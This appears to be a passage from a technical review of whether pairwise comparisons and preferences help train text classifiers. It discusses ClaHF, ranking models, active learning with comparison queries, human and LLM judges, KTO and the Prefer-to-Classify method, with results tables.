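Adding the true order of the other actions reduced the error by about one to two percentage points. With five actions, the reduction was about one point, which is weak evidence because the error varied by about 8 points between the ten datasets. The order helped far more for predicting the whole ranking. With 20 actions, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.97 with all pairs and 0.70 with only the pairs that included the best action.

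These rankings were correct for each example separately. A program that gives every "positive" sentence the same ranking adds much less knowledge. That knowledge is about the classes, and someone has to supply it.

For film reviews, the five-step scale determines most of the ranking. If the correct grade is "positive", then "negative" is two steps away and "very negative" is three, so ranking "negative" above "very negative" is reasonable. But "very positive" and "neutral" are both one step away, so the scale doesn't determine which should come first. Xu and colleagues put "very positive" first. For the review of the dragging plot, which mixes praise with a complaint, "neutral" is surely the better second choice. When the correct grade is "neutral", "positive" ties with "negative", and "very positive" ties with "very negative".

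Leaving a tied pair out may be better than guessing its order. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier found that replacing preferences with random ones hurt the predicted rankings more than omitting them. But even when they assigned 80 per cent of the preferences at random, leaving about 60 per cent of all preferences correct, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings stayed above 0.8. Always putting "very positive" above "neutral" for "positive" sentences, however, biases them all in the same direction, and more data won't cancel that out.

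Even where the scale is clear, its order can mislead a model about divisive texts. Suppose half of readers call a sentence positive, half call it negative, and nobody calls it neutral. Training with cross-entropy would lead to probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Ranking labels by their distance from the correct one puts "neutral" second for both groups of readers. With three classes, ClaHF gives each pair that includes the correct label a weight of 0.4 and the pair of wrong labels a weight of 0.2. The first group's preference for "positive" over "neutral" therefore has only twice the weight of the second group's opposite preference. The best-fitting scores correspond to probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, although no reader chose "neutral".

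In *Is an Ordinal Class Structure Useful in Classifier Learning?*, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009) tested whether the order of grades improves classification. They trained classifiers designed to use this order, first with the true order and then with shuffled ones. Some classifiers split the task into questions such as whether a text's grade is above "neutral". On 29 datasets made by cutting a numerical outcome into bins, all the methods benefited significantly from the true order. On 15 datasets with real grades, only methods built on linear models benefited significantly.

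Hühn and Hüllermeier argue that a linear model can separate low grades from high ones if the grades are arranged in order, but often can't separate an arbitrary mixture of grades from the rest. A more flexible model can do both. They used small conventional learners such as decision trees, but their reasoning suggests that a large pretrained model, which is very flexible, would gain little from the order. Several loss functions can also use the order of the grades without preferences.

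News topics and emotions have no scale. Xu and colleagues rank their labels by "semantic distance" but don't define it for either dataset. The news classes are world, sports, business, and science and technology, and no fixed ranking suits every business story. For a story about a chip maker's profits, science and technology is a close second to business, while for a story about trade sanctions, the second choice would be world news.

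The emotion classes are numbered from 0 to 5 in the order sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, so treating the differences between the numbers as distances would make joy the closest emotion to sadness. To find out which emotions are similar, a developer could ask people or measure how often the emotions' names appear in similar contexts. Either method would add information that the labels don't contain, and the developer could just as well add it to SFT by giving similar classes some of the probability in a soft label.

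### The words in the label descriptions

The reward model in ClaHF also receives a description of each candidate label, such as "Prediction: the emotion in the text is joy", which the SFT classifier doesn't. A classifier with a classification head represents joy only as class 1, but the reward model has learned a good deal about the word "joy" in pretraining, so it can connect the word with a message about a birthday party before it has seen any labelled examples.

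The information these descriptions add comes from the class names, not from the preferences. A language model trained with ordinary SFT to write its label as text gets the same benefit. Xu and colleagues compare ClaHF only with classifiers that have a classification head, so their results can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the rankings. The descriptions probably matter most when labelled examples are scarce. With 96,000 training articles in four news classes, a model trained with SFT has plenty of examples from which to learn what "sports" means.

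### Ranking texts by their grades

In *Rank over Class*, Atapour-Abarghouei, Bonner and McGough (2020) made text pairs from existing grades and reported a much larger gain than any in the studies above. Their model reads two texts and returns a score for each. Training penalises the model unless it scores the text with the higher grade at least 2 points above the other.

The main result comes from 6,943 tweets about self-driving cars, graded from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive. More than 61 per cent are graded neutral, and only 110 tweets are graded very negative. Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues set aside 100 tweets of each grade for testing, which left ten very negative tweets for training. The best classifier labelled 69.2 per cent of the test tweets correctly, compared with 91.6 per cent for the best ranking model.

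The ranking model's labels came from sorting the 500 test tweets from most to least positive and cutting the list into five equal parts. This method depends on knowing that the test set contained exactly 100 tweets of each grade. The classifiers did not have this information, and were trained on data in which almost two thirds of the tweets were neutral. The 22-point gap therefore combines any benefit of ranking with the benefit of knowing how many tweets had each grade.

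The balance of the test set affects the labels, although Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues argue that it makes no difference. Their reason, that the most positive tweets would come first however few there were, applies only to the ranking. If only 5 per cent of the tweets were very positive, the top fifth of a perfect ranking would contain at least 15 wrongly labelled tweets for every 100 in the test set.

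The other comparisons have similar problems. On food reviews rated one to five stars, the best classifier was 76.8 per cent accurate, while the ranking models ordered about 99 per cent of pairs correctly. These figures are hard to compare because random guessing gets half of all pairs right but only a fifth of star ratings, and no pair contained two reviews with the same number of stars.

On answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the best classifier scored 29.2 per cent and the best ranking model ordered 91.0 per cent of pairs correctly. The ranking model also had better data here, because Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues grouped the answers' vote scores into five classes for the classifiers but made the pairs from the original scores. Two answers in the same class could form a pair, so the preferences contained information that the class labels had lost.

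They acknowledge that ranking can't sort texts by topic, and that it can show which of two reviews is more positive but not whether either is positive. For the second problem, they propose reference texts with agreed grades. A review that ranks above a reference text everyone considers positive would then count as positive, with no need to know how many positive reviews the test set contains.

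## When does a comparison tell a learner more than a label?

New comparisons can add information that preferences computed from labels cannot, because a person or a language model reads both texts before deciding which is more positive. Whether a new comparison is more useful than another label depends on what the learner already knows about the texts and how often the answers are right.

### Sorting texts on a line

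If each review has a hidden positivity score, and readers call a review positive when its score is above zero, then a label shows only which side of zero the score is on. A comparison shows which of two reviews has the higher score, even when both are positive. Comparisons alone can't show where zero is, so the learner also needs some labels.

Once comparisons have put the reviews in order, the learner needs very few labels. For 1,000 reviews, about 12 are enough to determine all the labels. The learner first gets labels for the reviews at both ends. If they differ, it gets a label for the review in the middle, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats.

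Most of the work is in sorting, which takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or 10,000 for 1,000 reviews, whereas labelling every review takes only 1,000 answers. Sorting saves work only if a label takes more than about ten times as much effort as a comparison. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017; not the group behind ClaHF) gives examples where that could be true. A materials scientist may quickly see which of two recipes is more promising, but finding out whether either one works takes an experiment. Film reviews are a poor fit because anyone who has read two closely enough to compare them could probably label them too.

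### When labels alone need every text

Comparisons can also reduce the total number of questions if the learner knows some features of the texts and something about the shape of the boundary. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies this for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own questions.

Suppose two numbers describe each review, and a straight line separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. If 1,000 reviews lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from all the others. Even after 999 negative labels, the last review could still be positive, so in the worst case a learner needs all 1,000 labels.

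With comparisons, the algorithm of Kane and colleagues works in rounds:

1. It picks 30 reviews at random and asks for their labels.
2. It uses up to 30 comparisons to find the positive review closest to the line, q, and the closest negative one.
3. It draws the tightest outline around the positive reviews in the sample and finds q's two neighbours on it, p and r. It then labels as positive every review in the wedge that starts at q and opens towards p and r. It does the same on the negative side.
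4. It repeats this with the reviews that remain.

The inference in step 3 is always correct. Any review x in the wedge equals q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), where a and b are at least zero. Because the boundary is straight, the scores follow the same formula:

score of x = score of q + a(score of p − score of q) + b(score of r − score of q)

Neither difference is negative, because q is the positive review with the lowest score. So x scores at least as high as q and must be positive too. Labels alone would not show that q scores lowest among the positive reviews.

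Each round has at least an even chance of settling the labels of half the remaining reviews. A million reviews would therefore take at most about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions, compared with a million labels in the worst case.

This result does not extend to three features. Kane and colleagues found sets of points in three dimensions for which the number of questions grows in proportion to n, even with comparisons. They recovered the saving by adding assumptions, such as a margin, meaning an empty gap between the boundary and the nearest text. The number of questions then grows roughly as d × log(1/margin) × log n, where d is the number of features and the texts have a fixed maximum size. The common version of BERT represents a sentence with 768 numbers. For 10,000 texts, 768 × log₂ 10,000 is about 10,000, so the formula offers no saving until the collection is much larger. The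 proofs also assume that a flat boundary fits every label and that every answer is correct.

### Wrong answers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect answers. Their algorithm sorts the texts using noisy comparisons and cuts the sorted list into groups. To search for the boundary, it collects a few labels from one group at a time and assigns the majority label to the whole group. An ordinary active learner then trains on the resulting labels.

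When the boundary is flat and few labels are wrong, the number of labels needed no longer depends on d. The total number of questions still grows in proportion to d, as it does with labels alone, so comparisons replace labels without reducing the total.

Comparisons reduce the total number of labels and comparisons needed when the wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary. A higher value of the parameter κ means that labels near the boundary are closer to coin flips. With κ = 2, a target error of 10 per cent and d features, the total grows as 100 × d for labels alone and as 100 + d with comparisons. For 768 features, this gives 76,800 for labels alone and 868 with comparisons, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors.

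But this guarantee holds only if very few comparisons are wrong. The permitted share is on the order of the target error to the power 2κ, which is one in 10,000 here. A comparison counts as wrong only if it ranks a negative text above a positive one, which makes the requirement a little easier to meet. A later analysis, *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), improves on an older label-only method's bound only when κ is between 1 and 15/14, although the older method may not offer the same reliability.

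### Do people compare more reliably than they score?

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) argues that asking for comparisons can be worthwhile because people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. If they did, the data-processing inequality would apply, and comparing two reviews would give no more information than scoring them, since anyone with both scores can work out which is higher.

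They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. Each worker either estimated numbers or chose the larger of two items. To compare the error rates, the researchers turned the estimates into comparisons:

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
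| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

For search results and taglines, which have no correct answers, the percentages measure disagreement between workers. The times are for whole tasks, and putting the questions in pairs presumably halved the number of answers. If so, for circles, search results and taglines, a comparison took longer than a score.

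Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better final estimates, because each comparison gives only one bit. Shah and colleagues worked out the worst-case squared error of the best possible estimates. Suppose there are d items and n answers, and the noise has variance s² in scores and c² in comparisons:

error with scores = d × s² / n

error with comparisons = between 0.0008k × d × c² / n and (5 / k²) × d × c² / n

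The number k depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, and is never above 1/4. Comparisons are therefore certain to be better only if c² is less than s²/80, meaning the standard deviation of their noise is below about a ninth of that in scores. Scores are certain to be better only if c² is more than 5,000 times s². Most real tasks probably fall in the wide range between, where the formulas don't determine which is better. The formulas do show that the better choice doesn't depend on the number of items or answers, since d and n cancel.

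Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. For city distances, using comparisons instead of scores nearly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error than comparisons, 0.350 against 0.358, but the results varied too much between runs for this difference to be meaningful. Comparisons ranked the items better than scores in all three tasks.

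*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the closest evidence for sentiment. It compares two ways of collecting judgments on 3,207 English words and short phrases. On the rating scale, 20 people graded each term from −4 to 4. In best-worst scaling, people saw four terms at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. If the terms are A, B, C and D, and someone chooses A as most positive and D as most negative, that answer settles the order of every pair except B and C, or five of the six pairs. A term's score is the percentage of times people chose it as most positive minus the percentage they chose it as most negative.

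Both methods used about 64,000 answers. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the answers into two random halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
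| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling needed only about 30 per cent as many answers as the rating scale to reach a reliability of 0.95. People were inconsistent on the rating scale, giving a different grade 37 per cent of the time when they graded the same term twice.

Comparing the methods at an equal number of answers favours best-worst scaling, because each of its answers involves reading four terms and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure this effort. Reliability also doesn't guarantee correctness, and a classifier that only separates positive from negative doesn't need a finer ranking of clearly positive words. Still, the large gap on negated phrases suggests that comparisons help most with wording that people find hard to grade. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) later used the method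 on whole tweets.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often get these judgments from a language model, and comparisons tend to be more consistent there too. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a test in which two models judged six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. The models agreed on which of two pieces was better 87.7 per cent of the time when they compared the pieces and 74.6 per cent when they scored them. To reach the same reliability, scoring needed about seven calls to a judge per piece, while comparing needed 1.6.

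Two models can agree because they share a bias, so agreement with human judgments matters more. In the same work, comparisons matched the majority of human rankings 73 per cent of the time, against 63 to 69 per cent for scores. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a similar gain of 2.0 to 5.6 points on emotional reactions to news. However, its comparison scale pooled five models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash each scored alone, so pooling may explain part of the gain.

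Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that changes in style sway comparisons much more often than separate scores. They asked four open models from the Llama and Qwen families which of two chatbot answers was better. They then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts, and asked again. The losing answer won in about 35 per cent of cases. When the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order flipped in only 9 per cent.

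In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so a tie was correct. The models gave equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but chose "tie" in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons. When comparing two equally good answers, the models apparently chose based on differences in style. The tendency to give equal scores probably also explains some of the robustness of scoring, since a coarse scale hides small real differences along with irrelevant ones.

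Tripathi and colleagues also found that Llama models contradicted themselves in 8 to 11 per cent of cases, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle. The models tested are now old and answered without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges. But the risk also applies to text pairs, since a model comparing two film reviews might pick the more confident or longer one as the more positive.

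### Reward models without pairs

Even when developers have comparisons, they may not need to keep them as pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each pair into two examples, one marked a winner and the other a loser. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers and used its score as the reward.

They compared this classification method with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs. An existing reward model supplied the preferences in place of human annotators, with errors added at rates from 5 to 38 per cent. For each test prompt, a language model wrote 500 answers, the new reward model picked one, and the existing reward model scored it. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the preferences were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that rate. In a separate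 test at one fixed noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, applies the same idea to training the language model itself. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced DPO's pairs with single answers marked good or bad. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the reference model, and let z be an estimate of how far the new model has moved from the reference model overall. Training then maximises:

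value of a good answer = σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(β × (z − r))

DPO measures each preferred answer against its rejected partner, but KTO measures every answer against z and therefore needs no partner. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Training | School maths | Mixed hard tasks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
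| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO, both answers from each pair | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

KTO did much better than DPO on two of the three tests, even with half the answers removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to win when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions. This expectation fits the 10 per cent threshold that Sun and colleagues found for reward models.

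In both studies, an answer counted as good because it had beaten another answer, so the single labels came from comparisons. The studies show that a model can learn from the result of a comparison even when the loss doesn't pair the two answers, but they don't show that collecting comparisons is unnecessary.

Computer code provides a cleaner test, because a program passes or fails regardless of any other program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same programs to make pass/fail labels for KTO and pairs for DPO. It reports seven scores for each method, and the two methods never differ by more than 0.012. When the labels are absolute, pairing a pass with a failure seems to add almost nothing.

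Showing a model the alternatives when it makes a decision may not help much. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model that scored candidates one at a time was competitive on five benchmarks. Scoring candidates as a set helped with some tool choices and some yes-or-no decisions, but access to the other candidates did not guarantee that the model compared them effectively.

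### When a comparison is worth its cost

*Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) points out that k − 1 pairwise comparisons are enough to find the best of k labels in a knockout contest. An annotator would answer four questions to find the best of five film grades. Asking for the grade directly takes less work unless the annotator finds it hard to choose among all five, or the model can learn from fewer than four comparisons.

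The comparisons most worth paying for are between texts that share a label but differ enough for most readers to agree on which is more positive. If half of the reviews in a dataset are positive and half negative, about half of all random pairs contain one of each, and the labels already show which is more positive. Other pairs may be so similar that judges split almost evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.2 means that only about 55 judges in 100 would choose the more positive review.

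Errors further increase the effort that comparisons require. If each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong just over 10 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 6 per cent. Getting below the 10 per cent threshold would then take five judges, each reading two texts. The same effort could provide ten labels. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

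Mixing labels and comparisons can work better than using either alone. In simulations for *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. Ratings quickly gave a rough picture, and comparisons were worth the extra cost for separating the top items. Similarly, a film site that wants to show its warmest reviews first could compare the reviews already labelled "very positive". If it only needs to separate positive reviews from negative ones, extra labels for reviews near the boundary are probably a better use of its budget.

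## Does comparing texts with one another improve a classifier?

The main test of comparing texts is Prefer-to-Classify (P2C), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. P2C keeps ordinary SFT on labels and adds comparisons between texts as a second task. The finished classifier still labels one text at a time, so the comparisons can help only by changing what the model learns in training.

Both texts in a P2C pair have the same label, like the reviews of the dragging plot and the warm, funny film. The preference between the two texts therefore adds information that their labels don't contain.

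### Votes, crowd workers and GPT-3

Annotators' votes are the cheapest source of comparisons, and are free if a dataset's makers kept them. Of two texts with the same label, the one with more votes for that label counts as preferred. In the six datasets that Kim and colleagues used this way, five annotators had judged each text. Votes are a coarse measure, because with two classes the majority label always has three, four or five of them, so many pairs tie.

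Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provided the human comparisons. They saw two sentences with the same label and said which was more positive, more neutral or more negative, depending on that label. Two workers judged each pair, and a third judged it if they disagreed. If there was no majority, the pair counted as "no preference". Workers earned about $0.80 for ten answers, so two judgments on each of 5,000 pairs cost at least $800.

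The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 answered the same kind of question for about $8 per 5,000 pairs, a hundredth of the price. The prompt contained the two sentences and three permitted answers: sentence A, sentence B or no preference.

The three sources rarely agree. All three gave the same answer on only 10.7 per cent of the 5,000 pairs that the crowd workers judged, compared with about 11 per cent if each had picked at random among three answers. They gave three different answers on 19.8 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from how often each source answers "no preference", but it is still large.

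The sources can differ on which of two sentences is more negative. In one pair, the first sentence is "The buffalo chicken was not good, but very costly," and in the second, a customer has to find a cash machine to pay for everything. GPT-3 labelled the first as more negative, while the votes and the crowd workers favoured the second.

*Under the Surface* (2024) used the comparisons that Kim and colleagues released to look for a pattern in GPT-3's choices. It tested a crude rule that scores each sentence by its most expressive word, such as a word of joy in a positive sentence or of anger in a negative one, and picks the sentence with the higher score. For the pairs that differed most in such words, GPT-3's choices followed the rule much more closely than people's did. The buffalo chicken example fits this pattern, since only the sentence about the chicken is openly critical.

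### How P2C trains a classifier

P2C starts from a pretrained encoder, usually RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type model. A classification head on top learns from the labels with cross-entropy, as in SFT.

Three further heads learn from the comparisons. Each is a small two-layer network that takes a label and the encoder's output for a text, and returns a score for how well the text fits the label. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the head to score the preferred text above the other, or to give the two texts similar scores when neither is preferred.

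The three heads start from different random weights so that they can learn different things from the same comparisons. But because they share an encoder, they tend to become copies of one another. P2C therefore adds a diversity term that rewards differences between their predictions, measured by KL divergence.

This reward needs a small weight. Kim and colleagues varied the weight on DynaSent-R2, a collection of positive, neutral and negative sentences gathered partly by looking for ones that fooled a classifier. Accuracy was 73.06 per cent with a weight of 1, 71.44 with 2 and 57.05 with 10. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so with a large weight the model can gain more by making its heads disagree than by classifying well.

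So far, the comparisons reach the classification head only through the shared encoder. A consistency term connects them directly, on the hypothesis that a classifier should be more confident about the preferred text. If text A is preferred to text B for their shared label, then:

consistency penalty = max(0, probability of the label for B − probability of the label for A)

Suppose judges prefer the warm, funny film, but the classifier gives it a 0.60 probability of being "positive" and the dragging plot 0.64. The penalty is the difference, 0.04, and training adjusts the probabilities until the preferred text has the higher one. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order, which would penalize the classifier for ranking the texts as the judges do. This example uses the order that the hypothesis requires.

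Votes also show how strong a preference is, so P2C then asks for a gap of a certain size, m:

consistency penalty = max(0, m − (probability for A − probability for B))

Here m is the difference in vote share. If all five annotators called text A positive and three of the five called text B positive, m is 0.4. If the classifier gives the two texts probabilities of 0.90 and 0.64, the gap is 0.26 and the penalty is 0.4 − 0.26 = 0.14. This version trains the classifier on differences in vote share, which soft labels also contain.

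The last part of P2C is choosing which pairs of texts to compare. When votes are available for every text, P2C can compare any two texts with the same label, and it favours pairs with a large consistency penalty, the ones the classifier currently gets most wrong. The alternative is to favour pairs on which the three preference heads disagree. Kim and colleagues used this disagreement to choose pairs for the crowd workers. They began with 1,000 random pairs, trained a model on the answers, and then chose 2,000 more in each of two rounds.

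The full loss is:

total loss = classification loss + the three heads' preference losses − a × diversity + b × consistency penalty

The weights a and b are each 1 or 0.1, whichever does better on validation data. With human or GPT-3 comparisons, each training step uses 16 labelled texts and 16 pairs, so the encoder processes 48 texts instead of 16. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much compute as SFT for the same number of steps.

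### Accuracy on ten datasets

Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base for 20 epochs on each dataset and averaged the results over five random seeds. They used GPT-3's comparisons on four datasets with classes of unequal size. The table below gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, in per cent. For grammatical acceptability, it instead gives the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

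| Task | SFT | Best other training method | P2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 63.7 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| Spam in text messages | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Hate speech | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 88.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

The reported average fall in relative error, compared with SFT, is 11.55 per cent. That sounds larger than it is because relative error magnifies small changes where there is little error left. For spam, half a percentage point counts as a 16 per cent reduction. The average gain over the four tasks is 1.4 percentage points. Gains were larger for the classes that the model handled worst. Accuracy on the worst emotion class rose from 76.1 to 81.7 per cent, though this figure varied a lot between seeds.

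GPT-3 was a worse classifier than the fine-tuned models on all four tasks. Even with 20 examples in its prompt, its balanced accuracy on emotions was 47.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that P2C does more than copy GPT-3's knowledge of single texts. But a model that is poor at choosing among six emotions may still be able to score each tweet for how sad it is. They did not test such scores, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 had to compare texts.

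The votes allow a fairer comparison, because several other methods can use them too. Soft labels are one. Others give disputed texts less weight or drop them, set a margin according to the votes, or train a separate head for each annotator's vote. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Test texts | SFT on majority label | Soft labels | Best rival method | P2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 400 | 75.88 | 76.08 | 76.67 | 77.81 |
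| Politeness, Wikipedia | about 218 | 89.35 | 89.57 | 89.88 | 91.06 |
| Politeness, Stack Exchange | about 330 | 70.00 | 70.35 | 70.51 | 71.21 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1,966 | 81.92 | 82.67 | 82.67 | 83.15 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent-R1 | 3,600 | 80.43 | 81.10 | 81.14 | 81.50 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent-R2 | 720 | 71.23 | 72.15 | 72.15 | 73.06 |

P2C reduced error by an average of 7.59 per cent relative to SFT and 4.27 per cent relative to the best rival on each dataset. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. On the Wikipedia requests, a lead of 1.2 points amounts to two or three texts. No result on a single dataset is convincing, but P2C came first on all ten, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage.

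CS-KD, one of the methods compared with P2C, also trains on pairs of texts with the same label. It makes the predictions for the two texts more alike, but doesn't use information about which one is preferred. P2C did better than CS-KD on every dataset, so processing texts in pairs doesn't by itself explain P2C's results.

P2C's advantage over SFT was largest with very few labels. With 250 training sentences from DynaSent-R2, SFT reached 54.89 per cent, soft labels 57.75 and P2C 58.94. With 4,000 sentences, the advantage fell to 1.1 points. P2C also improved three other encoders, including RoBERTa-large, which rose from 75.62 to 77.71 per cent on the full dataset. Switching from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large without any comparisons gained 4.4 points, more than twice as much as adding P2C to RoBERTa-base.

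### Which parts of the method matter?

Kim and colleagues added the parts of P2C one at a time, using preferences from votes:

| Training | DynaSent-R2 | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.23 | 75.88 |
| With one preference head | 71.84 | 75.90 |
| With three preference heads | 71.92 | 76.43 |
| With the diversity term | 72.05 | 76.67 |
| With the consistency term | 72.67 | 77.67 |
| With selected pairs (full P2C) | 73.06 | 77.81 |

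Learning to predict preferences adds 0.6 points on one dataset and almost nothing on the other. Most steps change the score by less than the variation between seeds, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little, but the consistency term contributes the most on both datasets. This makes sense because that term acts directly on the class probabilities, whereas a preference head can improve its own predictions without changing the classifier much.

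The comparisons may still be useful even though the preference loss has little effect, because the consistency term also uses them. But the version with votes relies on vote shares as well as on which text had more votes. Kim and colleagues also ran a test that kept the three preference heads and varied only the extra loss. On DynaSent-R2, soft labels gave 72.29 per cent, consistency without a required gap gave 72.40 and consistency with one gave 72.67. On offensive tweets, the figures were 77.04, 77.54 and 77.67. Most of the consistency term's benefit therefore seems to come from putting texts in the right order, but the differences are again smaller than the variation between seeds.

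### Five thousand comparisons or five thousand labels?

A developer could spend money on labels for new texts instead of comparisons between old ones. Kim and colleagues tested both options on DynaSent-R2, starting with 7,500 labelled sentences and adding either 5,000 more labelled sentences or 5,000 comparisons. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five seeds for the overall figure. Annotators disagreed most on the "disputed" texts and least on the "easy" ones.

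| Training data | All texts | Disputed texts | Easy texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 labels | 69.03 ± 1.29 | 59.33 | 80.00 |
| 12,500 labels | 71.17 ± 1.35 | 57.86 | 84.21 |
| 7,500 labels and 5,000 human comparisons | 71.74 ± 1.04 | 62.08 | 83.01 |
| 7,500 labels and 5,000 GPT-3 comparisons | 71.46 ± 1.16 | 61.77 | 82.28 |
| 7,500 labels and 5,000 vote comparisons | 71.36 ± 1.19 | 61.16 | 83.11 |

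Comparisons and labels did about equally well. Human comparisons scored 0.57 points higher than extra labels, a difference of about four of the 720 test sentences, and the gaps between the last four rows are all within one standard deviation.

The difference was clearer on disputed texts, where accuracy was about 62 per cent with human or GPT-3 comparisons and 57.9 per cent with extra labels. A likely reason is that a comparison can mark a disputed sentence as the weaker example, whereas a majority label hides the dispute. Extra labels helped more on easy texts, but human comparisons gave a better-calibrated classifier.

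The 5,000 labels and 5,000 human comparisons took similar effort. Five annotators judged each sentence in the dataset, so the labels took 25,000 readings. Two or three workers made each comparison, and each read two sentences, so the comparisons took 20,000 to 30,000 readings. The labels also required 5,000 new sentences. That favours comparisons when texts are scarce, as they might be for a rare type of complaint, but not for film reviews, which are plentiful.

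The test does not isolate the value of the comparisons, because it changes the training method along with the data. The two rows with labels alone use SFT, and the other three use P2C with its extra heads and penalties. The comparisons also benefited from selection, since a model picked 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs shown to workers. Little selection was possible for the labels, because 12,500 sentences are nearly the whole training set of 13,065.

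The similar results for the three kinds of comparison are another reason for doubt. People, votes and GPT-3 all agreed on only about one pair in nine, yet the resulting classifiers were within 0.4 points of one another. Each source may contain different useful information, or much of the gain may come from the extra heads and penalties, regardless of the preferences used. Training P2C on shuffled preferences would help to settle this, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a test.

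One experiment used the pairs on which the three sources gave three different answers, about 990 pairs, and trained a separate model on each source's answers. The human answers gave the best accuracy and GPT-3's the worst, so the content of the comparisons does matter, at least for these pairs.

### What later work has made of text pairs

P2C's comparisons contain judgments that are missing from the majority labels used for SFT, so its results don't show whether pairs would help if they came from the labels alone. Hallaç and Oğul (2026) test this on essay scoring in *Pair2Score*, which cites P2C as a precedent. They used 3,911 essays by learners of English, with scores from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They first trained a small Llama model to predict which of two essays had the higher score, and then trained it to predict the scores.

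Hallaç and Oğul tried eight versions of training on pairs of texts, each on three kinds of score. Only four of the 24 averages were better than those from training on the scores directly. They measured agreement with the human scores by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large errors more than small ones. For grammar, direct training reached 0.679, and the versions with pairs ranged from 0.650 to 0.682. Hallaç and Oğul emphasise that the best version beat direct training on all three kinds of score, but picking the best of eight after seeing the test results favours the pairs.

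Ranking essays well did not lead to scoring them well either, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two. This fits the argument that pairs made from labels add no information beyond the labels, especially as most pairs joined essays whose scores differed by at least a full point. However, the model may have lost some of what it learned from pairs, because it finished training on them before it started on scores. P2C trains on both at once. Hallaç and Oğul suspect that their way of passing knowledge from the first stage to the second was too limited.

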